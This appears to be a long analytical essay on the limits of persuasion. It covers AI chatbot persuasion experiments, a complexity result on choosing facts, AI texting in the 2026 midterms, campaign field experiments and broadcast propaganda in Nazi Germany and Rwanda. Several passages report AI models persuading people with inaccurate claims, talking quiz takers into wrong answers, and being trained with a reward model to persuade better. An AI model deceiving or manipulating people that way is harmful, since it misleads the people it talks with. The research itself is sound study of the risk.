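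A listener can read or hear only so many words, however intelligent the persuader is. A rough calculation from the debater experiments suggests that this limit is close. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the smaller number of claims explains the whole reduction, each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points. Gaining another 10 points would then require nearly four more doublings, to about 540 claims. At the AI's average of about 50 words per claim, that is some 27,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading.

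The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, and its limit applies only to persuading people by making more claims. An AI that chose its claims better could be more persuasive with the same number.

### How hard it is to find the right facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, asks how difficult that choice is. In his model, a persuader has a collection of facts and wants the listener to believe a claim E with a probability of at least p. The listener revises beliefs by the rules of probability. The persuader must work out whether there is any selection of facts, R, for which

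π(E | R) = π(E and all the facts in R) / π(all the facts in R) ≥ p

Here π is the probability the listener assigns before hearing the facts. Choosing which facts to mention is difficult because one fact can change what another means. A minister's secret dinners with a banker look corrupt until the listener learns that the two are sisters, and may look corrupt again if the listener also learns that the banker has just won a government contract. So the persuader can't score each fact separately and mention the best ones. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 40 about a trillion.

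Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works. But nobody knows a method that finds a working selection quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Wojtowicz uses this difference to explain why persuasion works even when all the information is public. People could in principle have put the argument together themselves, but following an argument is much easier than finding it.

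The usual way to prove such a result is to show that a fast method for the new problem would solve an old one known to be hard. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, which asks whether some of the sets on a list between them contain every element of a larger set exactly once. His published proof has a gap because exact cover requires that no two of the chosen sets overlap, but his construction ensures only that no element belongs to all of them. The cases he constructs are easy to solve because every fact in them is consistent with the whole of the claim E. Adding a fact therefore never weakens the argument, so the persuader can mention everything.

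The theorem is still true, because a different construction works. It uses set cover, another problem known to be hard, which asks whether k or fewer of m given sets can together include every element (with k smaller than m). Each element becomes a possibility that counts against the claim, with weight m. There are also m possibilities that support the claim, each with weight 1, and one final objection of weight 1 that no fact can rule out. Each fact rules out the elements of one set and a different supporting possibility. The persuader has to remove every objection of weight m without losing too much support. If the threshold is p = (m − k) / (m − k + 1), the persuader can succeed exactly when k or fewer sets include every element. A fast method for persuasion would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

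Even if the proof is sound, the theorem shows only that some cases are hard. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking can be easy, for example when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader, who wants the average to look high, can just mention the high ones. In the model, the persuader also knows how the listener will react to every combination of facts, and a message just below the threshold counts as a complete failure. Real persuaders' task is harder because they know much less about their listeners, but easier because they can settle for a message that works fairly well.

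The difficulty also depends on how the problem is set up. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2015) studied a different model, where the persuader wants to influence which of several actions the listener takes. They found that how hard the persuader's task is depends on how the shared prior beliefs about the actions' payoffs are described. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) discusses a related problem, where the listener decides in advance how to respond to evidence. That problem is hard in general, but a fast method exists for one class of cases.

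The theorem applies equally to humans and machines, so it doesn't show that AI persuasion must stop near the human level. It does give a reason to expect diminishing returns from computing power alone. If a persuader had to try every selection of facts, each extra fact would double the work, and a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts. Good persuaders presumably use shortcuts, and an AI might find better ones.

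### What has made AI models more persuasive

A model needs people to practise on to learn persuasion, whereas it can learn chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Some sceptics expect the cost of practising on people to hold AI back. Barnes, however, expected persuasion to suit machine learning, because each attempt is short and feedback is easy to collect in large amounts.

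*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the best test of these expectations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to an AI model about a political issue for an average of nine minutes. They varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it had about the participant, and its post-training (further training after a model has learned from general text). They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

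| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
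| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% of claims accurate instead of 78% (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not reported |

Larger models were more persuasive, but each additional 1.59 points took ten times as much computing power. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest models at the time would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated benefit of size was 0.32 points and could not be distinguished from zero, although differences in post-training may have hidden a real benefit.

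*The Levers* compares its results with earlier work and suggests that model size may add even less to the persuasiveness of single written messages than to that of conversation. Conversation was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. This supports Barnes's emphasis on interaction, though nine minutes with a chatbot is very different from months with a companion.

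Post-training could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equally large, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, more than the gain predicted from 100 times the computing power. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. In their own post-training, they used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

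A government or a large company could easily afford to collect feedback on how well a model persuades people. At £12 an hour, the rate in the debater experiments, participants' pay for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would come to about £100,000. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their own transcripts, partly because transcripts that show how far each person's views moved could help someone train a persuasive model.

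But the reward model made commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. It was also trained on opinions measured right after a conversation, and most of the shift in opinion in the debater experiments was gone within ten months. Training a model for lasting change would mean waiting months for each round of results, so the sceptics may be right about feedback on lasting change, which matters most in a long contest.

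Of the instructions given to the model, telling it to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So did deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their experiences and listening without judgement. Both techniques depend on understanding the individual. A hypnotic persuader would presumably need to be much better at this, and nothing in the results suggests that the models were close to that level.

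Personalisation never added more than 1 point, whichever method the researchers used. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were also trained on data that included details such as age and party. This counts against the idea of combining many exceptional persuaders, because such a system has to match its approach to the person. But an assistant could learn far more about someone in a year of daily use than a survey records, so the evidence isn't decisive.

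The study found some evidence that AI does not rely on lying to persuade, although the accuracy results might suggest otherwise. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, a developer might be able to make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive, and an audience that learned to spot falsehoods would still face many true but one-sided claims.

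The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who disagreed at first, the shift would be 26.5 points. Such an AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. In the later debater experiments, mostly newer models using the same fact-based strategy made about 37 claims and shifted opinions by about 13 points. The two studies used different issues and control groups, so this doesn't show that progress has stopped, but persuasiveness does not seem to have improved as fast as the models' other abilities.

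### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuasion. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, repeats the prediction. They expect that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They predict the same for forecasting events such as elections.

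Scott Alexander, a writer who co-authored the forecast AI 2027, replied that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so there is no particular reason to think humans have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because they don't think biology fixes human ability. They argued that people improve by mastering tools, including AI, and they expect fairly simple tools to bring trained forecasters close to the best anyone could do.

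Both sides of this exchange, at least as the follow-up presents it, are mainly about forecasting. Persuasion differs in an important way because listeners can resist it. Alexander may be right that evolution did not produce the best possible speakers, but evolution also shaped listeners, and Mercier's argument gives some reason to expect them to be hard to persuade against their interests. The prediction about a human team with tools is informative only if "simple" excludes the most persuasive AI available. If the team could use that AI, it could copy out the AI's replies and would rarely lose.

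The donation experiment of 2026 comes closest to a test with professionals. AI raised more than three times as much real money as trained canvassers. But participants were giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, which many people would not call acting against their own interest. The canvassers also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas the prediction is mainly about teams and people using tools.

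The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested self-interest more directly, because quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Among those who would otherwise have been right, the share talked into a wrong answer was roughly twice as high with Claude as with the human persuaders, who were not professionals. But the quiz takers believed they were choosing the answer that would pay, so the result is evidence against the prediction only if it covers people who are deceived about their interests, rather than just people who knowingly harm themselves.

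Critics of the prediction have also cited suicides linked to long conversations with chatbots. These deaths matter a great deal for chatbot design, and they are a reason not to dismiss the influence of months of intimate conversation. But they do not show how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a trained person would have had less influence.

The prediction has therefore not been refuted, but its claim about trained humans looks much weaker than it did in 2025. A proper test would compare AI with teams of professionals who had prepared material, and would ask participants to give up something of their own that they clearly wanted to keep. Ethics committees would limit the stakes, so even that experiment would provide little evidence about whether people would make the sacrifices that a persuader might demand in a struggle for power.

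## How far can better persuasion move an election?

Better persuasion can decide a close election, but campaigns have rarely moved enough votes to overturn a lopsided one. In the best experiments in American general elections, letters, phone calls and doorstep visits had effects near zero. AI chatbots have had larger effects in experiments on candidate choice, but their effect in a real campaign would depend heavily on how many voters talked to them.

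### What campaign contact achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2018), is the broadest test of ordinary campaigning. They pooled 40 field experiments and added nine studies of their own with Working America, which canvasses door to door. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. More exactly, they think contact in the last two months persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the earlier experiments.

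In one set of experiments, canvassers visited people who had already enrolled in online surveys on many subjects. Some heard the case for a candidate and others heard a placebo message, and later surveys asked both groups about the race. The comparison included only people who came to the door, so it wasn't distorted by differences between those who are at home and willing to talk and those who aren't. In the last two months before the 2016 election, canvassing reduced support for the promoted candidate by an estimated quarter of a percentage point, with a standard error of about one point.

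So zero is a best guess, and the true effect could be somewhat different. When Kalla and Broockman combined their results with earlier ones on visits and phone calls, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The data are therefore consistent with visits that win over one person in 60, which could matter in a tight race, but not with an average of one in 20.

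The old idea that the two sides' efforts cancel out doesn't explain the small campaign effects here, because the researchers randomly assigned individuals to the two groups, and an opposing campaign could not aim its reply only at the people who had heard the message.

Persuasion early in a campaign works, but its effect fades. Kalla and Broockman give results for four campaigns in which researchers measured the effect more than once. The table shows these results in percentage points of support.

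| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislature | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, special election in Washington state | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not tested |

Only the immediate effects of early contact were statistically distinguishable from zero. A campaign that tested its message in June and measured a five-point effect might reasonably believe the message was powerful, but then see no effect from it in November.

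### Why voters are hard to move

Kalla and Broockman attribute this mainly to party loyalty and to how much voters have already heard. Early in a campaign, a canvasser can bring up a consideration that nobody else is talking about. By the last weeks, most voters have heard both sides' arguments in the news and remember the ones they care about, and the party label on the ballot outweighs most of what a canvasser could add. Fewer voters also have mixed loyalties than in the past. Americans' opinions on issues increasingly match their party, so a campaign has few facts that would give a committed Democrat a reason to vote Republican.

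Inattention also matters, since many people skip political ads and throw the letters away. But it can't explain the results of door-to-door canvassing, because canvassers spoke to those voters face to face.

Persuasion works better where voters have no party label to rely on, as it should if party loyalty is the main obstacle. Working America's canvassing before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. In North Carolina in 2016, the canvassers ended their visits by handing over leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support in the nonpartisan state Supreme Court race by roughly 9 points. In the governor's race, where the candidates had party labels, the estimated effect was under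 4 points and not significant.

A very good persuader would therefore probably gain more in a primary, a referendum or a country with weak parties than in an American general election. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that campaigns might one day develop more effective messages. Their experiments tested what campaigns actually did, so we can't use them to estimate what a much better persuader would achieve.

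### Advertising, in surveys and in the count

Political advertising gives some idea of how much the quality of a message matters, because professionals have made many ads and researchers can test them side by side. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week, participants watched campaign ads or a car insurance ad and then answered questions about the candidates. On average, a campaign ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically significant.

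They looked mainly for ads that worked much better than the rest, or that worked especially well on some voters, and found little sign of either. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. They could not distinguish the variation between ads from chance. For one test of differences between groups, the article gave the p-value as 0.96 when the correct figure was 0.0961, which made the data look more consistent with no difference than they were. The article's *Errata* corrects this and seven other errors, none of which changes a conclusion.

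If a presidential campaign's best ads are hardly more persuasive than its average ones, then skill as campaigns now practise it makes little difference. That could be because a thirty-second video leaves little room for skill, in which case skill might matter more in a conversation.

Surveys measure what people say they will do, so evidence from actual votes is especially useful. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment on digital ads with more than 1.1 million impressions and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was small, and they estimated it fairly precisely.

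*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) found a larger effect for television. American campaigns buy ads for whole media markets, each covering many counties, so people in neighbouring counties of the same state can see very different numbers of ads because a market boundary happens to run between them. The study compared such neighbours in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Where the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin was about half a point better.

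Total turnout hardly changed. Much of the gain seems to have come from a change in which party's supporters voted, so the ads may have won votes without changing many people's minds about the candidates. This still counts as persuasion, since the ads got people to act, but a campaign can gain only so much this way because a party can't turn out more supporters than it has.

Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated that the ads had a persuasion rate between 0.01% and 1.1%. They also found signs that each additional ad had about as much effect as the one before. If so, one side would have to show each person about 44 more ads than the other to move a presidential margin by one point. Television ads appear to have larger effects in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

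### Cambridge Analytica, Russian accounts and the value of targeting

People have often attributed surprising election results to a secret advantage in persuasion. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and claimed it could tailor political messages to their personalities. The firm worked for Ted Cruz, who lost the 2016 Republican primaries, and then for Donald Trump, who won the presidency, but neither result shows whether its messages changed votes. After examining the firm's records, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly common ones and that some of the firm's own staff had doubted its claims.

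Better-documented cases suggest that targeting helps, but only modestly. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used large amounts of data to choose where to show its television ads. Spenkuch and Toniatti report that the campaign estimated this had made its ads about 14% more efficient than in 2008. A gain of that size would raise an effect from 0.50 points to 0.57. This is consistent with the small benefit of personalisation in the experiments on AI and policy issues.

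Working America may have done better by experimenting on voters during the campaign. It canvassed a range of people early, measured who had changed their minds, and sent its canvassers to similar people in the autumn. A brief for campaigns from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017) credits this method with 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, compared with targeting by polls and intuition. That estimate is on the high side. In Kalla and Broockman's article, the estimated effects of the targeted canvassing in four races ranged from −1.0 to 2.8 points, and only one was clearly above zero. These estimates also come from comparing voters before and after contact, which is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Still, an AI system that learned from thousands of conversations a day could run this search much faster than a canvassing organisation, and it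 might find persuadable voters nobody would have thought to target.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on social media that had a large potential audience. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) matched the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and the most exposed tended to be strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

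This is good evidence against a large effect, at least on Twitter. It can't exclude a small one, which could have mattered because the election was very close. Trump's combined lead in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin was about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. If about 39,000 voters (roughly 1 in 360) had switched to Clinton in the right places, he would have lost. No survey of 1,500 people could detect an effect of that size. So nobody can prove that the Russian accounts didn't change the result, but the same is true of almost anything else that reached voters that year.

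### Expensive campaigns that lost

Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. A primary should have suited him, since persuasion works best in that kind of contest. His advertising probably had an effect, because his support in national polls rose to around 15% before his first debate, but the effect was too small for him to win and didn't last.

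AI-generated ads also had disappointing results in the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, estimated that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on them. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed a wooden horse full of left-wing politicians in Greek armour creeping into Michigan. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such ads failed partly because they were absurd, and said "true stories told by real people" tend to work better.

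The losses are weak evidence about the ads' effect. Candidates may spend more because they are behind, and voters often turn against the president's party in midterms. The ads might have gained candidates a point or two in races they still lost by five. The campaigns also used AI to make video cheaply, which doesn't require AI to be good at persuasion. The debater experiments instead tested a system that answers a person's own objections, which a few campaigns also tried in 2026.

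### Chatbots and candidate choice

In December 2025 the journal *Nature* published experiments on whether a chatbot could change which candidate people prefer. The researchers ran them before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. In each country, they told chatbots to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

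CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the American experiment. The researchers recruited 2,306 citizens, assigned them to chatbots arguing for either Trump or Kamala Harris, and asked them to rate their support for the candidates from 0 to 100. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes. When the conversation focused on policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump.

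The effect on votes depends on how many people change which candidate they support. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about 1 in 25 people in the United States, and about 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland, went from not supporting the candidate the chatbot argued for to supporting them. The American figure may be lower because voters already knew a lot about Trump and had settled loyalties, as Kalla and Broockman's explanation would predict.

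Whom the fraction counts makes a big difference, because only people who didn't already support the candidate could switch. If 1 in 25 is a share of all participants, and half of them supported the candidate from the start, the chatbot won over about 1 in 12 of the rest. If it is a share of only those who could switch, a campaign that talked to everyone would win over about 1 in 50, again assuming half were already supporters. A raw count of switchers also includes some people who would have changed their answer without talking to the chatbot.

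Myers and Rosenbluth also report that a conversation was about four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections, but those ads have little effect. Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 5.9 points when researchers measured the effect soon after the visits, more than the chatbots did in the American experiment. The two measures differ, so this doesn't show that canvassers are better. But the Ohio effect was gone by election day. A chatbot's effect measured straight after a conversation could also fade, and in the experiments on policy issues most of it did.

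### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

Several American campaigns used AI in 2026 to hold text conversations with voters. Usually a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, which provides these systems, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that by July.

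A campaign gives Convos its speeches, press releases and website, and the AI is supposed to discuss nothing else. During the conversation, the system scores the voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager supporter). The campaign gets the scores and can use them to decide whom to contact again. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it has trained its AI in deep canvassing. That technique did poorly in the experiments with British adults, but those participants were paid to stay and talk. A campaign texting strangers first has to keep them interested, and the listening involved in deep canvassing may be a good way to do that.

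Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or one for every 58. Vector had earlier told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond, a much higher rate than one conversation per 86 texts. The difference may be because Vector sends each person several texts, or because many responses are too short to count as conversations. All these figures come from the companies and campaigns themselves, and none of them measures votes.

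Vector says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, and it described one woman who told the AI a story about her parents' racism that she had never shared with anyone. An hour of conversation gives a campaign much more opportunity to persuade than a 30-second ad, but people who will text a campaign's chatbot for that long are unusual. They may be lonely, very interested in politics, or already supporters.

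The chatbots could also damage the campaigns that use them. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that they may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. A chatbot could repeat a mistake to thousands of people and leave each with a copy, so it could embarrass a candidate more widely than a canvasser who says something foolish at one door. Vector uses a second AI to check each answer before sending it.

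It is still unknown whether any of this changed votes. Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about the technology's effectiveness. A campaign could find out fairly easily by texting a random half of its list and surveying both halves after the vote.

### The vote arithmetic

Without such a test, the best available estimate combines the experiments' results with the reply rates. In a district where 300,000 people vote, one percentage point of the margin is 3,000 votes, or 1,500 switches, since each switch changes the margin by two votes.

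If each conversation has the effect found in the American *Nature* experiment, one switch per 25 conversations, and every switch lasts until the vote, the campaign needs 1,500 × 25 = 37,500 conversations. If only a third of the switches last, it needs 112,500. That fraction is an assumption, roughly in line with how much of a chatbot's effect on policy views remained after a month. At Vector's rate of one conversation per 86 texts, the campaign would need to send about 3.2 million texts in the first case and 9.6 million in the second.

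The calculation assumes that:

- people who answer a campaign's texts are as persuadable as paid participants in an experiment;
- 1 in 25 is a share of everyone who talks to the chatbot, and none of them would have switched anyway;
- each switcher leaves the opponent, when someone who had been undecided would change the margin by only one vote;
- all of them vote, and the other side does nothing in reply.

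Most of these favour the campaign. Even so, 3.2 million texts is more than ten for every voter in the district, and about as many as Vector had sent for all its clients combined. People who ignored the first text are presumably less likely to answer the ninth, so the reply rate would fall well before the campaign had sent all 3.2 million.

It may therefore be more realistic to start from the number of people who would talk to the chatbot at all. If C voters have a conversation, a share s of them switch, a share d of the switches last, and V people vote, the margin moves by

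200 × C × s × d / V percentage points.

Texting each of the 300,000 voters once would produce about 3,500 conversations at Vector's rate. The table also shows what would happen if a tenth or half of the voters took part.

| Voters who have a conversation | Switches per conversation | Share that last | Change in the margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 1 in 25 | One third | 0.03 |
| 3,500 | 1 in 25 | All | 0.09 |
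| 3,500 | Every one | All | 2.3 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 25 | One third | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 25 | All | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10 | All | 2.0 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 25 | One third | 1.3 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 10 | All | 10.0 |

The third row describes a perfect persuader, which turns every opponent it talks to into a supporter. With only 3,500 conversations, all with opponents, it would move the margin by just 2.3 points. A campaign that relies on texting would gain more from getting more people to talk than from almost any improvement in what the AI says to them. Companies whose assistants people already use every day can reach people much more easily, so the rows with 150,000 conversations are more plausible for them than for any campaign.

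Timing further limits the effect of persuasion. The effects of conversations in the last week would have little time to fade, but voters are hardest to persuade then, and human canvassers had no measurable effect that late. Summer conversations would meet less resistance but lose much of their effect by election day. A campaign could talk to people early and again just before the vote, but the same people would have to reply twice. It could also use the last weeks to get known supporters to the polls. Getting a supporter to vote adds only half as much to the margin as getting a voter to switch sides, but it may well be easier.

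### Close races and lopsided ones

Whether a given edge wins depends on how far behind the candidate is. In the same district, a candidate who is 0.2 points behind trails by 600 votes and needs 301 switches to win. That takes about 7,500 conversations if every switch lasts, or about 22,600 if a third do. A well-organised campaign might manage the smaller number. A candidate who is 10 points behind needs just over 15,000 switches, which would take more than 375,000 conversations in a district where 300,000 people vote. Even at the Canadian and Polish rate of one switch in 10, the chatbot would have to talk to half of those voters, and every switch would have to last.

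Nobody knows in advance which races will be that close, and polls are often wrong by several points. A party would have to pay for conversations in many districts and hope that a few were close enough for them to matter. Suppose there are 40 such districts, and the party's margins would otherwise be spread evenly between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point victory. An edge of 0.27 points would then win it about half an extra seat on average, and an edge of two points would win it four. Four seats can change who controls a closely divided legislature, but they change very little if the other party has a majority of 50.

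## What did propaganda achieve when one side controlled the media?

Control of the media has given propagandists real but limited power. The largest effects researchers have measured come from places where many people already sympathised with the message, where voters had few settled loyalties, or where the broadcasts were backed by a government with soldiers and police. Propaganda sometimes had the opposite effect on people who already disliked the message, and several governments that dominated the media have still lost elections.

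Broadcasting offers better evidence about one-sided propaganda than ordinary election campaigns, which reveal little because voters usually hear both sides. Radio and television signals weaken with distance and hills block them, so two similar villages may differ in whether they can pick up a station for reasons unrelated to their politics. If the villages then behave differently, the station is the likely cause. Most of the studies below rely on this comparison, though researchers usually know only who could have tuned in and have to guess how many did.

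### Hitler's speeches and German radio

Adolf Hitler is an obvious test of whether a gifted speaker can win power through speeches. His party's vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932, and many historians have given his speeches much of the credit. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, checked that explanation against the election returns. They counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, with people counted each time they came.

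Hitler favoured populous areas and, once he began campaigning by plane in 1932, places near an airfield, so simply comparing the places where he spoke with those where he didn't would be misleading. Selb and Munzert estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its past Nazi vote, the strength of the local party and other factors, including whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, had appeared there. They then paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with unvisited counties that had been about equally likely to get one, and compared how the vote changed in each.

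Most of the differences between the counties Hitler visited and the matched counties were within one per cent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, they gained less in the counties he visited than in the matched ones. Neither the number of his visits nor the size of his audience made a clear difference.

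The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had limited the campaign to six days by decree. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, and the places he visited shifted towards him, though by far too little for him to win. It may have helped him that Hindenburg did not campaign and that people voted within days of hearing Hitler speak. Selb and Munzert tested whether the effect of his speeches faded before other elections, but the results were inconclusive.

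The speeches could have influenced some of the people who heard them and still had a near-zero effect on a county's results. The attendance figures work out at about 10,000 people per speech, and the average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. To add one per cent of those voters to the Nazi total, a speech would have had to win over about 4 in every 100 people present, even if they all lived in the county. Many of them were presumably supporters already. The study is good evidence that Hitler didn't convert whole towns, but it doesn't show how he affected individual undecided voters. It also couldn't detect anything that moved the whole country at once, although Selb and Munzert think the press was too fragmented, and the public media too hostile to Hitler, to spread his message far. The speeches may also have brought in money and members.

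Hitler had no control over radio until he took office. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimated how well each area could receive broadcasts. While the democratic government was broadcasting political news that favoured its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Conservative politicians then helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933, and his government put his speeches on the air. By the election five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis instead.

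The Nazi party can't have become much better at propaganda in five weeks, so the reversal is strong evidence that control of the radio mattered. Part of the reversal may have happened because the anti-Nazi programmes stopped and their effect faded. The police were also arresting communists, and Nazi stormtroopers were beating up opponents, but this happened in areas with poor reception too, so it doesn't easily explain why areas with good reception moved further towards the Nazis. A more serious worry is that areas with good reception differed in some other way that only began to matter in 1933.

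Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis were in power, radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest where anti-Semitism had a long history, but the broadcasts backfired where it had historically been weak.

Schooling had a more lasting effect. Voigtländer and Voth's *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015) found, using surveys from 1996 and 2006, that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. The Nazis had children in their classrooms for years and silenced anyone who might have contradicted the teachers.

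### Rwanda's hate radio

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) is the best-known case of a broadcaster encouraging mass murder. Extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded the station in 1993, and it quickly became the most popular in the country. During the 1994 genocide, it called on listeners to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people between April and July.

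*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares Rwandan villages where hills caused differences in reception of RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people the authorities later prosecuted. They prosecuted about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for individual violence. Participation was about 12% to 13% higher when a village's RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher. He attributes about 51,000 participants, a tenth of the total, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect, so RTLM's influence seems to have come from its content.

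His figures imply that the station accounts for 29% of the militia participants (about 22,000 people) but only 7% of the other participants (about 29,000). He traces 6,000 of those militia participants to reception in their own village and the other 16,000 to reception in neighbouring ones. This fits with interviews in which perpetrators described how mobilisation worked. The broadcasts seem to have won over a few influential local people, who then went to nearby villages and recruited others face to face.

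The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was so important. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and what perpetrators said about it. He rejected the common belief that it was a primary cause of the genocide. According to The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?*, his view is that the station had at worst a "second-order impact", which could not compare with face-to-face mobilisation by local leaders. In a 2019 chapter with the same title as his 2007 paper, he accepted that radio had some marginal effects and that RTLM instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

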